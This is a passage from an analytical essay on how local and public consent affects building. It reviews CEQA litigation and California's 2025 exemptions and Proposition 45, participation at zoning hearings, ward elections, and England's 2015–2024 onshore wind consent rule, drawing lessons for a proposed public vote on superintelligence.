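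This doesn't mean the suits prevented half of California's new homes. A suit against a 5,000-home development that would take 15 years to build adds all 5,000 homes to the count, though only a few hundred would have been built in any one year. Many of the homes will go ahead once the case ends. About a fifth of the 198 suits challenged plans or regulations rather than buildings. The challenged plans had room for more than a million homes, 456,643 of them in Los Angeles, but most were only homes that someone might build in future. Stopping such a plan could do more harm than stopping a building, though nobody can say how many homes it would prevent.

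The Rose Foundation, an environmental nonprofit, commissioned a rival count from a housing consultancy. Davis Vanguard's *Group Believes Lawsuits Under CEQA Affect Only a Small Fraction of Projects* reports that the count found suits filed in 2019 challenged less than 10% of the homes California produced that year. Both figures could be correct, since they cover different years, 2019 and 2020. The foundation also says that fewer than a quarter of the suits from 2019 to 2021 challenged housing projects. Removing suits over plans and regulations from Hernandez's total lowers her 39% to about 31%, so the two sides must also have classified some other cases differently.

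The foundation's best-known figure is that opponents sued over only 1.9% of projects between 2013 and 2021. The Hoover Institution's *What is CEQA?* explains that this counts every project that needed CEQA review documents, not just housing. As with the low estimates for federal review, many of these projects were probably too minor for anyone to oppose.

Both sides have a stake in CEQA. The Holland & Knight team complained in *Rose Reports that CEQA's Perfect As Is*, published in Fox and Hounds Daily, that two law professors who worked on an earlier Rose report represented CEQA plaintiffs. Hernandez admits that she profits from the costs CEQA imposes.

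O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues, at the University of California's Berkeley and Irvine campuses, identified all 2,001 projects of five or more homes that 20 cities and counties approved between 2014 and 2017, then searched court records for suits against them. Opponents had sued over 55 of the projects, or 2.8%, which contained 6.9% of the homes. The rate ranged from none of Fresno's 64 projects to five of Long Beach's 27.

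| Source | What it counted | Share that opponents challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Rose Foundation | All projects with CEQA review documents, 2013–21 | 1.9% |
| O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues | Approved housing projects in 20 places, 2014–17 | 2.8% |
| O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues | Homes in those projects | 6.9% |
| O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues | Those projects that had a full impact report | 23% |
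| Rose Foundation | Homes challenged in 2019, against that year's production | under 10% |
| Hernandez | Homes challenged in 2020, against a year's production | just under 50% |

Hernandez objected, in comments that Holland & Knight (2022) republished, that the 2.8% includes buildings that officials had no discretion to reject, which CEQA doesn't cover. She is right, but counting only the roughly 1,630 projects that needed discretionary approval raises the rate to just 3.4%, even if all 55 suits were against those projects. A more serious problem is that the study covers only approved projects, so, like the federal data, it leaves out those that developers didn't pursue for fear of a suit. It also leaves out suits against plans.

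O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues found that a lawsuit delayed developers by almost two years. Plaintiffs won only four of the 55 cases and lost 20, while 30 ended in a settlement or voluntary withdrawal. Hernandez reports that plaintiffs win about half of the CEQA cases that reach an appeals court. The two results are compatible, because most cases never get that far and those that do are probably the closer ones.

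The evidence that residents of rich neighbourhoods sue most is mixed. In her study of 2013 to 2015, Hernandez examined suits against 14,000 homes in the Los Angeles region and found that 78% of the challenged apartment projects were in whiter, wealthier areas. But she also notes that developers prefer to build apartments where prices are high, so wealthy areas could account for most of the suits even if their residents were no quicker to sue. O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues allowed for this by calculating the share of approved projects that were challenged in court. In the cities, opponents filed suit against 2.3% of projects in the most advantaged areas, 4.5% in the next group and 3.3% in areas with few resources. With so few lawsuits, those differences could easily be due to chance.

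### CEQA or local discretion

Lawsuits against 3% of projects could not by themselves explain why approval takes so long. O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues blame local government more than CEQA. The median approval time for apartment projects was 26.6 months in San Francisco and 5.4 months across the bay in Oakland. It was 9.8 months in Los Angeles and 16.5 in neighbouring Santa Monica. All four cities were subject to the same state environmental law. Only about 9% of San Francisco's projects went through the fullest review, an environmental impact report, and 72% relied on an earlier study.

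Zoning limits housing before anyone applies for a permit. San Diego allowed dense housing on just 3.2% of its zoned land. Developers can't propose apartments on the rest unless the city changes the rules, so opponents don't need lawsuits to stop them there.

Defenders of CEQA use these findings to argue that the law is a scapegoat, but its effects are hard to separate from those of local discretion. CEQA applies to a building only when officials have discretion over its approval, and planners may work slowly because they expect a lawsuit. Projects with impact reports had by far the highest rate of litigation, possibly because cities order the fullest study when they expect to be sued. Still, planners in Oakland and San Francisco have the same reason to fear a suit, so that fear is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between the two cities.

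Most opponents also had legal grounds other than CEQA. Only 16 of the 55 projects faced claims under CEQA alone. Another 37 faced CEQA claims combined with others, usually that the project broke the city's own land use rules, and two faced no CEQA claim. If CEQA had been repealed, opponents of more than two-thirds of these projects could still have sued, though perhaps with a weaker case.

### Unions and business rivals

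Critics say some plaintiffs care little about the environment and sue to get something else. According to Holland & Knight (2019), former governor Jerry Brown complained that unions use CEQA suits, and the threat of them, to make developers agree to hire only union members. Hernandez describes groups with environmental-sounding names that turned out to be fronts for construction unions, shop workers' unions or rival petrol station owners.

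Some self-interested suits are documented. In Redwood City, a neighbouring business, which was not a competitor, sued over 20 affordable homes that the charity Habitat for Humanity planned to build. O'Neill-Hutson and colleagues found the case in court files, and it was the only suit in their data against a development made up entirely of affordable housing. The evidence that unions and rivals sue through front groups is weaker, because Hernandez took her examples largely from press reports, which she says she did not investigate independently. She also found that established environmental organizations brought only 13% of the suits between 2010 and 2012, but the other plaintiffs were not necessarily fronts, since people often form a group only when they hear about a project they dislike.

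The Rose Foundation counted 13 CEQA suits by unions between 2019 and 2021, about 3% of the total. A reader of the Davis Vanguard pointed out that this count leaves out threats to sue, which he called the unions' most common tactic. If a threat works, the union doesn't have to sue. More than half of the suits over housing ended in settlements, and the parties can keep the terms private. So there is good evidence that unions sue occasionally, but how often they use CEQA to win labour agreements is unknown.

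### The 2025 exemptions

In the summer of 2025, Newsom and the legislature exempted most urban housing from CEQA through Assembly Bill 130 and Senate Bill 131. The main exemption covers infill housing, meaning homes built in already developed areas. According to the Los Angeles Times article *California business leaders want voters to expedite environmental reviews for housing, infrastructure* (2025), the new laws removed a source of leverage that opponents of development had held for more than half a century. But sites larger than 20 acres, including many old shopping malls, do not qualify, and the exemption does little for rural areas.

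The evidence on results is thin. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters rejected Prop. 45. The battle over California's housing crisis continues* (2026) reports an estimate by Jordan Grimes of the Greenbelt Alliance, an environmental nonprofit, that cities have permitted some 18,000 homes since AB 130 passed. This is not an official count, and Grimes was arguing that the state didn't need to go further. If he means homes that used the exemption, they would be roughly an eighth of what California normally builds in that time. Some would have won approval anyway, and permitted homes have not necessarily been built.

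The exemption came fifty-three years after the Mammoth ruling. That probably overstates how long the public waited, because nobody knows when a majority came to want the change. The wait was eight years if counted from 2017, when Newsom, who was not yet governor, wrote that California was short by 3.5 million homes.

Lawmakers had created so many exceptions to the law that people called it "Swiss cheese". Hernandez says most of these helped politically favoured projects and had conditions that few developers could meet. Senate Bill 35 of 2017, which removed environmental review for some housing, worked better. Cities used it to approve about 14,000 homes between 2018 and 2020, 77% of them affordable, according to the Rose Foundation's *New Empirical Study Shows the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) Helps Communities* (2021). State officials also began siding with developers in court.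 In CalMatters' *How environmental law is misused to stop housing* (2023), Attorney General Rob Bonta defends his decision to support a city that opponents had sued for approving affordable homes.

Reform came too late for some developers. Eden Housing, a nonprofit, spent five years fighting lawsuits over a 130-unit affordable project on the eastern edge of the Bay Area. It expected to start construction in 2026 and says the delay cost $29 million, or about $223,000 per home.

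### The voters' answer

The California Chamber of Commerce sought to go further with a ballot measure, which qualified as Proposition 45 in June 2026. It covered "essential" projects, including housing, clean energy, water and transport. Mondaq's *CEQA Reform Qualifies For The Ballot* (2026) explains that agencies would have had 365 business days to finish an impact report, and that developers could have sued to enforce the deadline. Courts would generally have had 270 days to resolve a lawsuit.

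In July, 73% of likely voters supported the measure, according to the Public Policy Institute of California. By October, support had fallen to 46%, with 50% opposed. Voters rejected it in November, with 54% against in the early count, according to KCLU's *California gives props a thumbs up...or down* (2026).

On the day they voted on Proposition 45, Californians also approved billions of dollars in bonds for affordable homes and loans to home buyers, so they were not simply hostile to housing. KALW's *State voters appear to reject ballot measure making it easier to build* (2026) reports that opponents had warned the measure would speed up data centres, though the Chamber denied that it would let them avoid review. Others objected that the 2025 exemptions already covered most urban housing, so the measure would mainly help developers build on the edges of cities. A consultant for the supporters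 said that opponents had spent twice as much on advertising, although the supporters had raised more money overall.

CBS News' *Prop. 45, measure to change California's environmental review, rejected by voters* lists business groups and the state Republican Party in favour, and the Democratic Party, the Sierra Club and the construction unions against. The unions' opposition fits the claim that they value CEQA as leverage. But the measure would also have let developers of housing under 85 feet tall use the faster review without paying the state's prevailing wage, which was reason enough for a union to oppose it.

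This vote complicates the charge of vetocracy because a majority chose to keep the reviews, at least when the alternative was this particular package. In 2025, the legislature had scaled back CEQA by an ordinary vote, without asking the public. If a ban on superintelligence could end only by referendum, a proposal to lift it might start with broad support and lose that support during the campaign, as Proposition 45 did.

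Paul Shafer of the California Council for Affordable Housing, which backed the measure, doubts that lawmakers will attempt anything as ambitious for many years. Ethan Elkind, who directs a climate programme at Berkeley's law school, said that for housing in built-up areas "it's not really about CEQA at this point". He thinks lawmakers should now address local rules that forbid apartments in areas zoned for single-family houses.

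## Who speaks at housing hearings, and how the size of the electorate matters

Political scientists have identified who speaks at zoning hearings by matching speakers to voter registers. The speakers tend to be older and whiter than other voters and to own their homes at higher rates, and in Massachusetts most oppose the proposed housing. It is harder to show that speakers change decisions. But towns that switched to electing a councillor for each neighbourhood then permitted about a fifth fewer homes, which suggests that the size of the electorate matters as well as who turns up.

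### Planning and zoning boards in Massachusetts

For *Who Participates in Local Government?* (2018), Einstein, Palmer and Glick collected the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017. Massachusetts requires detailed minutes, and most towns in the area record the name and address of every member of the public who speaks. The researchers noted whether each speaker supported a project, opposed it or took no side, and matched 2,580 of the 3,123 speakers to the state's voter register. They looked only at proposals for more than one home that needed a board's permission, which were probably more controversial than projects that needed no hearing.

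The speakers were 59 years old on average, eight years older than other registered voters in the same towns. Women made up 43% of them, compared with 51% of other voters. Speakers had lived at the same address for longer (17 years rather than 12, judging by voter registrations) and had voted in half of recent elections, compared with about a quarter for other voters. The register does not show who owns a home, so the team checked property records for one town, Arlington. Renters were 39% of its population but only 22% of its 85 speakers. That gap is too large to be due to chance, though Arlington may not be typical of the other 96 places.

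Opponents made 63% of the comments and supporters 15%. Almost a quarter of the opposing comments mentioned traffic, and nearly 15% mentioned flooding, often in a particular basement or street. One man in Foxborough commissioned his own traffic study. Nearly 11% of opponents mentioned the neighbourhood's character, which some activists regard as code for excluding poor people and people of colour. A man in Beverly, which is 83% white, complained that the town would end up looking like Chelsea, which is mostly Hispanic. Most comments about character had no explicit link to race.

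Older people and men were more likely to speak, but they were no more likely to object than the younger people and women who spoke, so age and sex don't explain why so many speakers opposed housing. Democrats were more supportive of housing than Republicans, but only 19% of Democrats' comments were in favour. The hearings attracted objectors of many kinds. Olson's account of organized groups would predict this, because a new building's drawbacks fall on its neighbours, while many of its future residents don't yet live in the town.

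The way towns announce hearings adds to the imbalance. Massachusetts law requires them to mail a notice to the owners of nearby land. A tenant next door may not hear about the project, because the notice goes to the landlord.

### Support for housing in general and next door

In 2010, Massachusetts voters decided whether to repeal Chapter 40B, a law that lets developers of partly affordable housing bypass local zoning in towns where less than 10% of homes are affordable. In the places Einstein and colleagues studied, 56% voted to keep it. In Cambridge, 80% did, but only 40% of the comments at hearings there supported the proposed housing. The team examined 70 towns with at least ten comments each, and supportive comments made up less than half in every one.

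They take this difference as evidence that the people at hearings hold different views from the wider public. But part of the difference probably arises because the referendum was about housing across the state, while each hearing concerned a particular building. The same person could vote for the law and object to the building. In a survey, the political scientist Michael Hankinson found that some people support more housing across their city but oppose it near their own homes. Renters may have this attitude too. Einstein and colleagues cite Hankinson's evidence that renters in expensive cities expect a new development to push up their rents.

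Supporting more housing across a city can be consistent with opposing it nearby. A renter might reasonably believe that 10,000 new homes across the city would lower rents, but that one expensive new building next door would raise hers. If most people reason this way, most neighbours will object to each building, even though most of the city wants the buildings as a group. The speakers at a hearing could then accurately reflect the neighbours' views but misrepresent the city's. A poll of the neighbours who stayed at home would show how well the speakers represent them, which the comparison with a referendum cannot do.

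### Making it easier to speak

Attending a hearing can mean giving up an evening, finding childcare and sitting through hours of other business. If these demands keep renters and younger people away, online meetings should attract a more representative group. Einstein, Glick and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Still Muted*, when the pandemic forced the Massachusetts boards to meet online. They matched 798 people who spoke between March and September 2020 to the voter register, this time using property records for all the towns.

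Online meetings made little difference to who spoke. The share of homeowners was 25 percentage points higher among speakers than among voters generally. The gap was 22 points for people over 50 and 13 points for white people. Opponents of new housing made up 61% of participants and supporters 13%, almost the same as in person.

No more than 21% of comments were supportive in any group, whether the team sorted them by homeownership, race, sex or party. Replacing some of the older white homeowners with renters like those who already attend would therefore still have produced very little support. Renters who never attend may think differently, but these data don't include their views.

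The pandemic was an imperfect test because it hit renters and Black and Hispanic residents especially hard and left many young parents looking after children at home. Many people may also not have known about the online meetings.

California provides a better comparison, because its cities stopped allowing remote comments at different times. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings in 115 Californian cities. During the pandemic, 96 of these cities let the public speak live by video or telephone, and 61 later stopped. City clerks often gave reasons unrelated to who was speaking, such as an expired software contract, so it is fairly safe to compare cities that had stopped with cities that had not yet stopped.

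The estimated effect of ending remote access was 1.8 fewer public speakers per meeting, compared with an average of about 16 before the pandemic. The evidence for this effect is weak, although the paper's abstract presents it as a real reduction. If ending remote access made no difference, chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large about a third of the time (p = 0.33).

Martin and Venugopal also found no clear change in the speakers' average age, race, sex or party, though the average for age may hide opposite effects. In cities where speakers were already older, their average age fell by 3.6 years when remote access ended, perhaps because some of the oldest could not easily attend in person. In cities with younger speakers, it rose by 5.9 years, perhaps because people with jobs and small children dropped out. This rise is only marginally significant, and researchers who divide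 a sample several ways can expect to find some differences by chance.

### Differences between the two states

Martin and Venugopal also made the largest comparison so far of speakers with registered voters, matching more than 100,000 appearances by members of the public to the voter register. They found that about one registered voter in a thousand speaks at a council meeting in a given year. The table shows their results alongside those from Massachusetts. Its first three rows compare speakers with other voters, except for the Arlington figure, which compares them with the town's population.

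| | Massachusetts boards, in person | Massachusetts boards, online | California city councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 8 years older | Share over 50 is 22 points higher | 4 years older |
| White share | Not measured | 13 points higher | 16 points higher |
| Homeowners | 17 points higher (Arlington only) | 25 points higher | 4 points higher |
| In favour of the housing or development | 15% | 13% | 25% |
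| Against it | 63% | 61% | 14% |

The last two California figures cover land-use comments that a language model scored as strongly for or against development. On average, these comments slightly favoured building, the opposite of the Massachusetts result. One likely reason is that Martin and Venugopal could not separate developers and their representatives from the rest of the public. The type of meeting may also matter, because city councils debate general plans and zoning rules as well as single buildings, and people may be readier to support a plan than a building on their own street. The finding that speakers overwhelmingly oppose housing is solid for Massachusetts planning and zoning boards, but it may not hold for every public meeting.

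The gap in homeownership is also much smaller in California. Council meetings cover policing, parks and budgets as well as housing, so they give renters more reasons to attend. Still, agendas with more land-use items attracted more people without noticeably raising the share who were homeowners. One might have expected a larger share if homeowners came mainly to protect their property.

Repeat speakers are more prominent in California than in Massachusetts. About a quarter of California speakers came more than once, and they accounted for 62% of all appearances. In Massachusetts, 83% of speakers attended only one meeting, which looks more like neighbours reacting to one project than a standing group that opposes everything.

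### What owning a home changes

A study by Andrew Hall and Jesse Yoder, reported in Route Fifty's *The Problem With Homeowners Being More Likely to Vote* (2022), found that buying a home made people substantially more likely to vote in local elections, particularly when zoning was on the ballot. The study combined property deeds with two decades of election records for 18 million people in Ohio and North Carolina, and compared the same people before and after they bought. Homeowners are usually older and richer than renters, so a turnout gap between the two groups would not prove that ownership makes people vote more.

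Speaking at a meeting takes more effort than voting. Yoder (2020), in *Does Property Ownership Lead to Participation in Local Politics?*, matched property records in California and Texas to comments at city council meetings and found large inequalities in who took part. In a summary for the American Political Science Association, *Does becoming a property owner motivate individuals to participate differently*, Steelman reports that becoming an owner motivated people to participate differently in the cities Yoder studied.

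People often buy a home when they start a family or decide to settle in a town, and either could explain some of the change by making them care more about local politics. The zoning result suggests that property values also play a part. It supports calling homeowners organized incumbents, since they have a financial reason to keep housing scarce.

### Whether speakers change the decision

Minutes show who spoke and how the board voted, but not how it would have voted if nobody had spoken. Every town in Massachusetts has to hold hearings, so a researcher can't find out by comparing towns there that hold them with towns that don't.

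*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which used an AI model to classify speakers in recordings of council meetings, found that members of the public had a median of only 10% of the speaking time. In the Californian data, only about 1% of council votes failed, and 87% were unanimous. If speakers have much influence, they probably have it before the final vote, when developers can still change or withdraw their plans.

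Einstein and colleagues traced two projects where this happened. In 2016, a developer asked the Cambridge planning board for permission to turn an abandoned warehouse into four homes. Neighbours complained about density, parking and the risk that their houses would sink. Board members cited these complaints when they asked for studies of the parking and the ground. Three months later the developer returned with both studies, a plan for three homes instead of four, and two parking spaces per home instead of one.

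In Worcester, a poorer city, neighbours objected to a proposal for 36 condominiums in 2015. The zoning board postponed its decision and told the developer to meet the neighbours again. He cut the number to 24, but the neighbours still opposed the project and board members still had doubts, so he withdrew it.

In both cases it is easy to see how objections led to the outcome, but two projects cannot show how often this happens. The team chose these cities partly because they expected officials there to favour new housing, which makes the outcomes more striking. A suburban planning board member told the team that public objections seldom led her to reject a project, though she would delay it considerably. In their survey of 115 mayors, 60% said that a small group with strong views influenced housing development more than majority opinion did. The mayors may be right, but a mayor who wants more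 housing has a reason to describe its opponents as few.

The political scientist Alexander Sahn has tested commenters' influence on a larger scale, using about 42,500 comments at San Francisco's Planning Commission. *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024), a summary by the pro-housing campaign group California YIMBY, reports that the commission was more likely to approve projects that attracted favourable comments, and that its decisions matched the preferences of white speakers and neighbourhood groups more closely than those of other speakers. The group's earlier summary, *Stacking the Deck* (2022), adds that the decisions also matched business groups' views more closely than those of pro-housing groups.

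This correlation does not prove that the comments had any effect, as California YIMBY acknowledges. A badly designed building might attract complaints and also fail on its merits, and commissioners might simply agree with neighbourhood groups. Sahn's results and the Cambridge and Worcester cases together make it likely that speakers have some influence, but they don't show how many homes speakers prevent.

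Sahn also found that people living near a proposed building were more likely to comment, and their comments tended to be negative. Comments from people further away were mostly positive or neutral. Whether "the public" wants a building may therefore depend on how large an area that public covers.

### Citywide and district elections

American towns elect their councils in two main ways. In an at-large election, everyone in the town votes for every seat. In a ward or district election, each neighbourhood chooses its own councillor. When a town switches systems, the same people live there, but each councillor has to please a different group of them.

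In *Warding Off Development* (2022), the economist Evan Mast compared the change in housing permits in towns that switched to ward elections with the change elsewhere over the same period. He found that the switch reduced the number of homes permitted by 20%. Towns don't typically switch because of housing, so a dispute over building is unlikely to explain both the switch and the fall in permits.

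The overall estimate has been fairly stable, but the gap between apartments and single-family houses has not. Mast (2020), an earlier working paper, estimated a 24% fall in building overall, with falls of 47% for apartments and 12% for single-family houses. In the 2022 version, the effects on the two types were similar. The earlier pattern fitted neighbourhood opposition better, because apartments usually attract more of it. The newer estimate still shows that ward elections reduce building, but it gives less support to the view that they do so mainly by blocking apartments.

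The Upjohn Institute, where Mast worked, gives his explanation in *Switching local government ward system may depress new housing construction*. A councillor with support across the city can survive a decision that one neighbourhood hates, but a ward councillor who defies her own neighbourhood may lose her seat.

Suppose a town has nine wards and could build one apartment block in each. Each block would cost its own ward $100,000 in traffic and lost views, but would save each of the nine wards $20,000 in rent, or $180,000 in total. A councillor who answers to the whole town should therefore approve it, but the councillor for the ward where it would stand sees a net loss of $80,000 and opposes it.

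The other eight councillors could outvote her. But if councillors habitually defer to each other on projects in their own wards, the council will reject all nine blocks. Every ward then ends up $80,000 worse off than if the town had built them all. Ward elections give no councillor a formal veto in this example, but deference has the same effect.

Citywide majorities can also treat a neighbourhood unfairly. In the same town, eight wards could vote to put all nine blocks in the ninth. That ward would then bear $900,000 of the costs and receive $180,000 of the benefits. Michael Hankinson and Asya Magazinnik also studied cities that moved from citywide to district elections, and found that the change made the siting of new housing fairer. A neighbourhood's power to refuse housing can protect residents whom the rest of the city would outvote, even if the city builds fewer homes as a result.

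### A nationwide electorate

A national vote on superintelligence would involve far more people than housing hearings do. About two-thirds of adult American citizens voted in 2020, while one in a thousand registered voters speaks at a Californian council meeting each year. Voters are also more representative than speakers, though not perfectly so. According to Martin and Venugopal, the white share of voters in 2020 was 4 points higher than the white share of citizens old enough to vote, while the white share of council speakers was 16 points higher than that of registered voters. Evidence from hearings would be more relevant if an agency decided whether to lift the ban after inviting public comments, because organized groups could then supply most of the comments.

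Mast's result doesn't imply that a national electorate would be more willing than a local one to approve superintelligence, because his explanation depends on the drawbacks of new housing being local. Residents of a ward oppose an apartment block because they bear the drawbacks while other wards share the benefits, and a citywide electorate includes the people who benefit. The dangers that worry supporters of the Statement on Superintelligence would reach everyone. A larger electorate would not add voters who were safe from them, so the 20% figure can't be used to predict a national vote.

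American voters might instead approve superintelligence too readily if most of the profits went to Americans while the risks were worldwide, because many of the people at risk would have no vote. Those voters would resemble the eight wards that put all the apartment blocks in the ninth.

The gap Hankinson found between support for housing citywide and support for it nearby doesn't carry over easily to superintelligence. People can favour housing as long as it is built elsewhere, but superintelligence would affect the whole world. The gap carries over more easily to data centres, because they have neighbours. Voters might still accept superintelligence in principle but reject each specific proposal to allow it.

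A large electorate can also overrule local refusals. Massachusetts voters kept Chapter 40B by 58% to 42%, even though it lets developers bypass zoning in the voters' own towns. That is only one case. Switzerland holds energy votes both nationally and in its cantons, so it offers a more direct test of whether larger electorates refuse less often.

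## Local approval of wind and solar farms in England and the United States

Speakers at an American zoning hearing can only try to persuade the board. England went further from 2015 to 2024, requiring every new wind farm to have the backing of the local community. This written requirement lasted long enough to show how officials interpret a consent rule and how a government ends one. The United States has no national equivalent, but hundreds of counties and towns have passed their own restrictions on wind and solar farms.

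### The 2015 rule

Greg Clark, the minister for local government, came from a party that had promised in its manifesto to give local people the final say on wind farms. In *Local planning* (2015), a written statement to Parliament, he set two conditions for any proposal with one or more turbines. First, the site had to be in an area that a local or neighbourhood plan had identified as suitable for wind energy. A map showing where the wind was strong enough did not count. Second, the developer had to consult local communities and show that the planning impacts they identified had been "fully addressed and therefore the proposal has their backing".

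The statement did not define the affected community or the share of it that had to agree. It left both as "a planning judgement for the local planning authority", usually the council. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for public buy-in but similarly does not define the public or how much of it must agree.

Under Clark's wording, a developer who dealt with the impacts therefore had the community's backing. Windemer (2023), a report from the University of the West of England, points out that the government dropped the word "therefore" when it moved the test into the National Planning Policy Framework, its main statement of planning policy. Developers then had to deal with the impacts and, separately, show that the community backed them.

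English planners normally weigh a project's benefits against its harms, but the 2015 rule made it hard for cheaper electricity or lower emissions to outweigh a complaint that the developer had not resolved. If a resident objects that she will see the turbines from her kitchen, the developer can move or shorten them, but she will probably still see them. On a strict reading, the developer has then not "fully addressed" the impact. According to Farmers Weekly's *Why England’s onshore wind planning rules need reform*, the wind industry's trade body, RenewableUK, argued that a council could therefore reject a wind farm because one person objected.

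In UK Parliament's *Planning Update* (2023), the government later acknowledged reports that councils had treated a handful of objections, and sometimes one person's, as proof that a proposal lacked support. Ministers said they had never intended this. They named no cases, so it is unclear how often a single objection was decisive.

A rule read this way would stop most wind farms, even where most residents welcome them. If each of 100 households independently has a 2% chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is about 13% (0.98^100).

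Some decision-makers applied the rule less strictly. Bristol had designated no areas for wind, and its planning officers warned in 2020 that approving a turbine on Severn Road might expose the city to a legal challenge. They still saw no reason to refuse it, because many local people had supported the plans. A West Lancashire officer wrote that it would be unreasonable to treat the lack of designated areas as a blanket ban. When the developer of three turbines at Hameldon Hill in Burnley appealed, a planning inspector concluded that the project's benefits outweighed its failure to comply strictly with the rule. The rule was government policy rather than an Act of Parliament, so these officials had to take it into account but could decide that other considerations mattered more.

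### Applications before and after

Windemer compared the six years before the rule with the seven years after it, using the government's database of renewable energy projects. The figures leave out withdrawn applications and applications to replace existing turbines.

| New onshore wind farms in England | 2009–2014 | 2016–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 282 | 14 |
| Turbines in those applications | 1,232 | 20 |
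| Approvals | 159 | 12 |
| Turbines approved | 737 | 21 |
| Capacity approved | 1,624 MW | 48 MW |

Approved capacity fell by 97%, mostly because developers stopped applying. Developers had applied for two of the 12 approved projects before the rule took effect, and those two account for eight of the 21 turbines. Ten of the 14 later applications were approved, a higher success rate than before 2015. Developers had probably learned to apply only where they expected to win. The fall in English applications shows this kind of deterrence, which can't be seen in counts of American lawsuits.

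The requirement for a designated area was a large part of the obstacle. Windemer found that only about 10% of local planning authorities had identified suitable areas, and that none of the 2,990 neighbourhood plans she checked had done so in a way that met the rule. Her conclusion that no new wind farm could win permission in the other 90% of authorities is too strong, since most of the 12 approved projects were outside any designated area. But those 12 approvals, most of them for a single turbine, would have done little to reassure a developer considering a large investment.

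Many councils kept wind farms out by doing nothing, because a site stayed closed to turbines until somebody acted to open it. Some told Windemer that they lacked the staff to update their plans, and 18 said, without having gathered any evidence, that their area was unsuitable. One respondent said that many councils avoided the subject in case it derailed other parts of the plan, such as housing targets. Great Yarmouth's council reasoned that areas should be chosen through neighbourhood plans, which residents approve by referendum, because wind farms needed the community's full backing. But most neighbourhood plans never mentioned wind.

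### The rule or the loss of subsidy

In June 2015, the same month as the planning rule, the energy secretary, Amber Rudd, announced that the government would stop offering new subsidies for onshore wind. In *Ending new subsidies for onshore wind*, she argued that Britain already had enough projects in the pipeline. Either change could have reduced applications. Bolsover council said it had not designated any areas because the government had become less favourable to turbines that communities opposed, and because the funding changes had made turbines a poorer investment.

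The two policies ended at different times, which helps to separate their effects. Subsidies returned in 2021, but the planning rule remained. If the lack of subsidy had been the main obstacle, applications should then have started to recover. Instead they fell to a record low, averaging about one megawatt of new capacity a month shortly before September 2023, according to a Guardian analysis reported in LBC's *England hits ten-year high in onshore wind farm applications*. They recovered only after the government began to relax the rule. Wind farms take a long time to prepare, so some of the recovery may be a late response to the subsidies, but the timing suggests that the planning rule was itself a serious obstacle.

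Scotland is another comparison, because it also lost the subsidy but was not subject to the English planning rule. Farmers Weekly notes that developers kept building turbines there when construction in England had almost stopped. This is only moderate evidence that the rule was to blame, because some of the Scottish turbines may have had permission and a subsidy from before 2015.

The rule also cannot explain the whole difference between England and Scotland. In the two years or so after England abolished it, developers proposed 438 megawatts of onshore wind there and 5,280 in Scotland. Scotland is windier and has more empty land, so it would have attracted more wind farms than England under any planning policy. Even with the subsidy and without the rule, English applications might still have fallen somewhat after 2015 as developers used up the best sites. But the fall from 282 applications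 to 14 is too large for that to be the main explanation.

### How the rule ended

The Conservative government tried to soften the rule in September 2023. Councils could identify suitable sites by quicker routes than a full development plan, and developers had to show they had addressed the impacts "appropriately" rather than "fully". Ministers told councils to consider the views of the community as a whole.

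The UK government's *Onshore wind national planning policy reform* (2023) reports that 52% of respondents to a consultation question on the change disagreed with it, while 24% agreed. Some opponents wanted the government to remove the special tests altogether and treat wind like other renewable energy. Others worried that a minority could still block wind farms that most people favoured. The respondents chose to take part, so they are no more representative than the speakers at a housing hearing.

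Labour won the general election in July 2024 and abolished both tests within days. The UK government's *Policy statement on onshore wind* (2024), which took effect on publication on 8 July, called the 2015 rule a "de facto ban". According to Full Fact's *What does the Chancellor mean when she talks about ending ‘ban’* (2024), the rule never formally banned turbines.

The rule lasted nine years and ended in one day. Ministers had created it by a written statement, so they could repeal it without an Act of Parliament or the agreement of any community. It would have been much harder to end if only the public whose consent it required could remove it, or if it had been written into a statute that several veto players had to agree to change.

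National opinion probably favored repeal. Regen, an energy organization that welcomed the change, cited polling in July 2024 that put public support for onshore wind at 78%. As with housing, this doesn't mean that 78% of the people near any proposed site wanted it, but it does suggest that a national vote and a series of village votes would have had different results. The rule also had a democratic origin, since the Conservatives won the 2015 election after promising it, although people vote for a party for many reasons.

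### Proposals since the repeal

Wind farm applications in England have recovered more in number than in size. Developers submitted 45 plans in the year to March 2026, the most in a decade. That is close to the 2009–2014 average of 47 a year, if the two counts are comparable. But proposals since the repeal have averaged only two turbines, compared with just over four in the earlier period. Only one English proposal has exceeded 100 megawatts, compared with 18 in Scotland, according to *«Παιχνίδι» ξανά με την αιολική ενέργεια στην Αγγλία*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis on the Guardian's analysis.

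New proposals rose from a low of one megawatt a month to about nine before the 2024 election and 36 at the beginning of 2026. The first increase followed the 2023 softening, which some campaigners had dismissed as having no meaningful effect, but some developers may instead have been preparing for a Labour victory. RenewableUK's figures show a slower recovery, but the 233 megawatts submitted in 2025 still exceeded the 188 it counted for all of 2016 to 2024 (Energy Global's *RenewableUK* (2026)).

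Few of these proposals will have produced any electricity yet. An onshore wind farm can take four to nine years to go from early planning to operation, and many proposals fail before then. Building would therefore take years to recover fully, even if developers had regained all their confidence on the day of the repeal.

Labour has also moved some decisions away from councils. Central government decided on the larger wind farms in England until 2016, when the Conservatives gave that power to local authorities. In April 2025, ministers asked the Commons to approve an order on onshore wind and solar in the national planning regime for major infrastructure (Parallel Parliament, 2025). FarmingUK's *Farm wind turbines could avoid full planning process* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt small farm turbines from needing a full planning application, though farmers would still need the local authority's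 prior approval.

### What local refusals cost

The best-known estimate of the cost of refusing British wind farms comes from *The economic costs of NIMBYism* by Stephen Jarvis, an economist at the London School of Economics. Jarvis used data on thousands of permit applications for wind and solar projects. He first used house prices to estimate the harm to nearby residents, a method called hedonic analysis. If homes close to a new wind farm lose value compared with similar homes further away, the difference shows how much buyers dislike living near it.

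Jarvis found that planning officials were particularly sensitive to these local costs, especially when the people affected were wealthy. This supports the claim that organized incumbents have more influence over permits than other people do, but it doesn't show whether wealthy residents complained more effectively or officials protected expensive property without being asked.

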